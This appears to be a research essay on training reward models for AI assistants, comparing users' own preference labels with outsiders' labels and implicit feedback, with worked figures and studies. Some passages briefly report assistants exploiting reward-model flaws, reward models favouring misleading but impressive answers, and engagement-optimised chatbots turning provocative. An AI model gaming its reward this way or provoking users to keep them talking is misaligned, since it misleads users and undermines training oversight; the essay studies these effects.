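The extra confidence affects the assistant less than one might expect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behavior, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an assistant without this restraint may exploit flaws in the reward model. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

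new odds of answering A = old odds × e^(d/τ)

When τ is 1, an assistant that initially gave each answer half the time learns to answer A 90% of the time from outsiders' labels and 60% of the time from users' labels. The assistant trained on outsiders' labels is overconfident, but it satisfies 58% of users, compared with 52% for the other, because it gives the majority's answer more often. When τ is 0.1, both assistants answer A at least 98% of the time, and the difference between them almost disappears.

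Confidence matters more when there is a third option, such as a slightly longer answer C that covers both readings. People who want B will prefer C to A. Suppose that a quarter of those who want A also prefer C, because they don't mind the extra sentence. Then 55% of users choose C over A (the 40% who want B, plus a quarter of the 60% who want A). Only 32.5% of outsiders do, because 90% of them think the user wants A. A reward model trained on users' labels would score C higher, which gives all users what they asked for, while one trained on outsiders' labels would score A higher, which fails 40% of users. The same reasoning applies to clarifying questions, which look unnecessary to an outsider who feels sure what the prompt means.

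### Noise, bias and missing context

Collecting more outside labels helps with random noise. Suppose that raters have the same preferences as users, 60% for A, but click on the wrong response one time in five. A's share falls to 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.24, so the scores move closer together, but A stays ahead. It takes about 280 labels to distinguish 56% from an even split with reasonable confidence, compared with 100 for 60%. A reward model seldom needs that many for one prompt, because it also learns from labels on similar prompts.

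When most outsiders prefer a different response than most users do, collecting more outside ratings makes the majority label more likely to be wrong about users, because it reflects outsiders' preference more reliably. Suppose that 55% of users prefer the shorter of two responses, but only 45% of outsiders do. With 11 outsiders, the shorter response would still win a majority 37% of the time by chance. With 1,001 outsiders, it would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

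If the prompt leaves out what the user needs, more labels or different labelers can't fix the problem. The 60% limit in the example applies to any assistant that must choose between A and B, because people who want A and people who want B send the same prompt. The assistant has to get the missing information by asking the user or from information it already has about them, and the reward model needs that information as input too.

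More preference data does not always improve a reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, with labels from people and AI models. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model, but adding pairs that had passed their checks did.

They also tested how much human annotators improve when given more information. The scores below are averages over several standard reward model tests.

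| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task, what a user would want and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 |

Annotators who saw only the conversation and responses, as outsiders usually do, added very little. The largest gain came with the tools and checking procedure, which help with facts and working code. The notes helped less, perhaps because an AI model had drafted them and could only guess what the user wanted. But most of the tests measure things like correctness and safety, and only one consists of users' votes, so the experiment would largely miss any improvement in understanding users.

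### Whose labels are in the training data?

Most of InstructGPT's labels came from outsiders. The labels covered 33,000 prompts, with no customer contributing more than 200. The contractors had written some of the prompts, so a few of the labels may be first-party. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select contractors who could spot harmful responses and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Such people may represent the public better than a random contractor.

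The workers who rated responses for Anthropic's HH dataset held the conversations themselves. At every turn, a worker saw two possible responses and chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness half of the project, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful response. In the other half, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, so they were hardly users, even though the conversations were their own. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data.

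*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and these workers on 320 comparisons. The check probably used the workers' original labels, in which case it compared first-party and third-party ratings, though it wasn't designed to. The 63% is about ten points below the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors. It is low even though the dataset excluded pairs where the worker had only the weakest preference, which should have removed many close calls.

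The figure can't show who was at fault. Some workers may have had private reasons for their choices, but others clearly made mistakes. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts.

The reward model trained on these labels did surprisingly well by Anthropic's own standard. On an earlier set of comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the intended response 86% of the time, while another project had found that people averaged 75%. In each of its three most confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading response above one that admitted ignorance. This would be expected if the workers' random errors had averaged out but their shared bias toward impressive answers had not. Having raters hold the conversations themselves doesn't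 protect a reward model from that kind of bias.

### How well do reward models predict users' votes?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, the main test of reward models on first-party ratings. Part of the test consists of 16,038 Chatbot Arena battles, in which 6,120 people voted on responses from 20 AI models. *Diffusion Reward Models* still used the test as one of its benchmarks in September 2026.

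In the original results, 13 reward models matched between 57% and 67% of the votes, excluding ties. A rule that chose the longer response matched 60%, a higher share than five of the 13 reward models. GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched up to 68%. The PhD students who judged battles for VisionArena matched only 72% of voters' choices, so these figures are better than they look. But they still leave a lot of room to improve on a rule that considers only length.

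On battles where the user had preferred the shorter response, the 13 reward models' accuracy ranged from 39% to 63%. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would do worse than usual on these battles, because length helps predict votes. Still, three of the models picked the rejected response about 60% of the time, which suggests that they relied heavily on length.

#### Does predicting votes make for better training?

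The same researchers then used nine of the reward models to train assistants, starting each time from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The researchers then trained the assistant to prefer the highest-scoring response to another chosen at random. They put the resulting assistants on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

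| Reward model used in training | Share of votes it matched | Correlation with voters' ranking of 20 AI models | Arena score of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original assistant) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
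| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Users liked the best trained assistant only slightly more than the original. Its lead of 38 points means it wins about 55% of battles between the two. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, although the small declines in the table could be due to chance.

How often a reward model matched single votes had a correlation of about 0.7 with the score of the assistant trained with it, while how well it ranked whole AI models had a correlation of about zero. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 AI models almost exactly as voters did, but it was the worst of the nine reward models at predicting single votes, and the assistant trained with it did no better than the original. Agreement on averages is therefore not enough for training, because a reward model has to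 choose between responses that the same assistant wrote to the same prompt, and an accurate ranking of assistants doesn't help with that.

The experiment also tested the reward models on RewardBench, an older test whose labels researchers had checked by hand. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce trained assistants that scored lower. Taken at face value, these results mean that a test built on users' votes helps people choose a good reward model, while one built on outsiders' labels would lead people to choose a worse one. With only nine reward models, however, a measured correlation of 0.7 means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers had also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and differences among high scorers on a test often mean little. Votes also decided which assistant was best, so if voters like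 attractive formatting, a reward model that favors it would have an advantage. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly.

#### Newer reward models

Reward models have since become much better at this test. One version of Skywork-Reward-V2 matched 79.8% of the votes, compared with 66.6% for the best reward model in 2024. That is about as high as we could expect if voters choose the better response 80% of the time, as the VisionArena figures suggested.

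This skill may not carry over to new votes. Another version of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 8B, matched 70.6% of the votes in the test. When *DualEval* tried this same public reward model on 891 more recent battles, it matched about 62% overall. The newer battles may have been harder to predict because they were closer contests between stronger AI models, but Arena's own reward model matched about 75% of them. The drop could also be because some of the test's votes were in the public data used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The researchers who built the test had warned about such leaks and suggested replacing the votes regularly.

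### Users' labels against outsiders' labels

*DualEval* also comes closest to comparing a reward model trained on users' labels with one trained on other labels. Arena trained its reward model on more than five million human preference pairs, presumably votes from its own site. The other model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI models had checked. Besides the 13-point difference in accuracy on votes, the two ranked 18 AI models very differently. Rankings based on Arena's reward model correlated at 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboards for coding, mathematics and expert questions, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for those based on Skywork-Reward-V2.

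These differences can't be attributed to users' labels, because the reward models differed in too many other ways. Arena's has 32 billion parameters and Skywork's has 8 billion. The starting model also matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data, one from Llama 3.1 and one from Qwen3, and the Llama model matched 6.7 percentage points more of the votes in the 2024 test. That is half the difference found in *DualEval*, with no change in labels. Arena's reward model also had an advantage because it was tested on votes from the site that presumably supplied its training data.

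No one seems to have published a controlled comparison of the same reward model trained separately on users' and outsiders' labels for the same responses. PRISM-X showed that tuning an assistant on users' own ratings can please users, but it did not include a version tuned on outsiders' ratings of the same responses.

The experiment would be cheap with AI models as the outsiders. One of Arena's public releases contains about 100,000 battles, and relabeling them all would cost around $800 at the average price Han and Kim paid for their AI judges. Researchers could then train one reward model on the votes and another on the AI judge's labels, and test both on later votes. Human outsiders would cost far more, but a few thousand battles might be enough to show a large difference.

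Even if votes clearly outperformed outside ratings, a reward model trained on votes might suit Arena's voters better than other users. Fradkin and colleagues point out that voting is voluntary, so the data reflect who chooses to use Arena and who then chooses to vote.

### Can developers filter out careless users?

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. This gives OpenAI labels from its own users at almost no cost, but users have no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to identify the users who choose carefully in *Users as Annotators*.

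They would have a stronger and a weaker AI model write the two responses. Suppose that people who pay attention prefer the stronger model's response a share m of the time. A user with attentiveness t, on a scale from 0 to 1, then chooses it with probability

1/2 + t(m − 1/2)

A fully attentive user might choose the stronger model 70% of the time, while someone who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then estimates each user's attentiveness from their record. The developer keeps only the labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the training of AI models in their experiments.

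The method needs a fairly long record for each user. If m is 0.7 and the developer keeps everyone who chose the stronger model in at least 12 of 20 votes, a quarter of the random clickers will pass and 11% of the fully attentive users will fail. Most arena voters have cast too few votes for this, but regular users of a commercial assistant might supply enough.

The method also depends on outsiders more than it first appears to. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with m at 0.6, or barely attentive with m at 1. To resolve this, Cai and Li mostly assume that m is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few tens of examples. With 50 examples, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If a careful user likes the weaker model's plainer style, the method will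 classify that user as careless and discard the kind of preference that outsiders don't share. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users when their prompts differ, which might help.

Filtering has limited benefit because random clicks are the least harmful kind of error. Users who pay attention half the time provide a quarter as much information per label, so a developer could compensate by collecting four times as many. A company with hundreds of millions of users may find that easier than deciding whose preferences to trust.

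### Learning from what users say next

Most users never rate a response, but their next message often shows what they thought of it. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants.

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues had an AI model sort follow-ups by level of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit praise. They treated a relevant follow-up question as a mildly good sign and dropped messages that remained ambiguous. This left 186,000 responses, each with a score from 1 to 4. The reward model learned to predict the score of a single response instead of choosing the better of two responses.

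The 8-billion-parameter version matched 62.5% of the votes in the 2024 Arena test, while eight conventional reward models matched between 59.2% and 64.6%. Learning from users' reactions therefore predicted other users' votes about as well as learning from purpose-made preference labels, but no better. The new reward model beat all eight on a test of choosing correct answers and on a test in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, but their reward model also started from a newer language model than most of the others, which may be why it was better at spotting errors.

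When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the ones with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. This fits the idea that individual tastes and habits act like noise when a reward model has no information about who is asking, and that this noise averages out better over more people.

#### When users complain about a correct refusal

Users often objected when an assistant had rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had an AI model find these complaints and correct the labels, which changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, the smaller version of their reward model ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them. It also ranked helpful answers to harmless requests first more often, 97.0% of the time instead of 72.0%, so the uncorrected complaints had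 mainly trained it to rank refusals of any kind lower.

A tiny share of labels can have such a large effect if they all point the same way and make up much of what the reward model learns about refusals. The correction also makes the final labels partly third-party ratings, because an AI model interpreted each user's message and judged which complaints were unjustified. Few people would want to let the user decide about dangerous requests, but for other complaints the same AI model could easily dismiss a problem that only the user can see, as the AI judge did with many of the corrections that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected.

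#### Side effects of rewarding engagement

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues tried even simpler signals. They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, and the users' replies to them. They trained a separate model to predict each signal, such as whether the user replied at length. They then had the chatbot write 20 possible responses and chose the one with the best predicted reaction.

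Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's, and an AI model checked them for unwanted behavior. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons the chosen responses won minus the share they lost.

| Predicted reaction used to choose the response | Lead over original, percentage points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17% | 9% |
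| User replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User replies positively, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| User replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing responses that would keep the user talking made the chatbot more provocative, perhaps because people answer when something annoys them, while choosing responses that would please the user made it less provocative. The percentages seem to come from about 200 responses per row, so the differences in unfriendliness may be due to chance. Choosing responses that would get joyful replies halved the share of controversial responses, and that difference is less likely to be chance.

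The signals came from real users, but outsiders judged the results. Pang and colleagues did not test the new versions with users, so nobody knows whether users would have liked them better or talked to them longer. The GPT-4o update did reach users, but OpenAI didn't report the effect of users' clicks separately. A developer could also combine users' reactions with other evidence. *DSArena* proposes this for data-analysis agents. Users' choices would measure how useful and clear a report is, and automated checks would measure whether the statistics are right.
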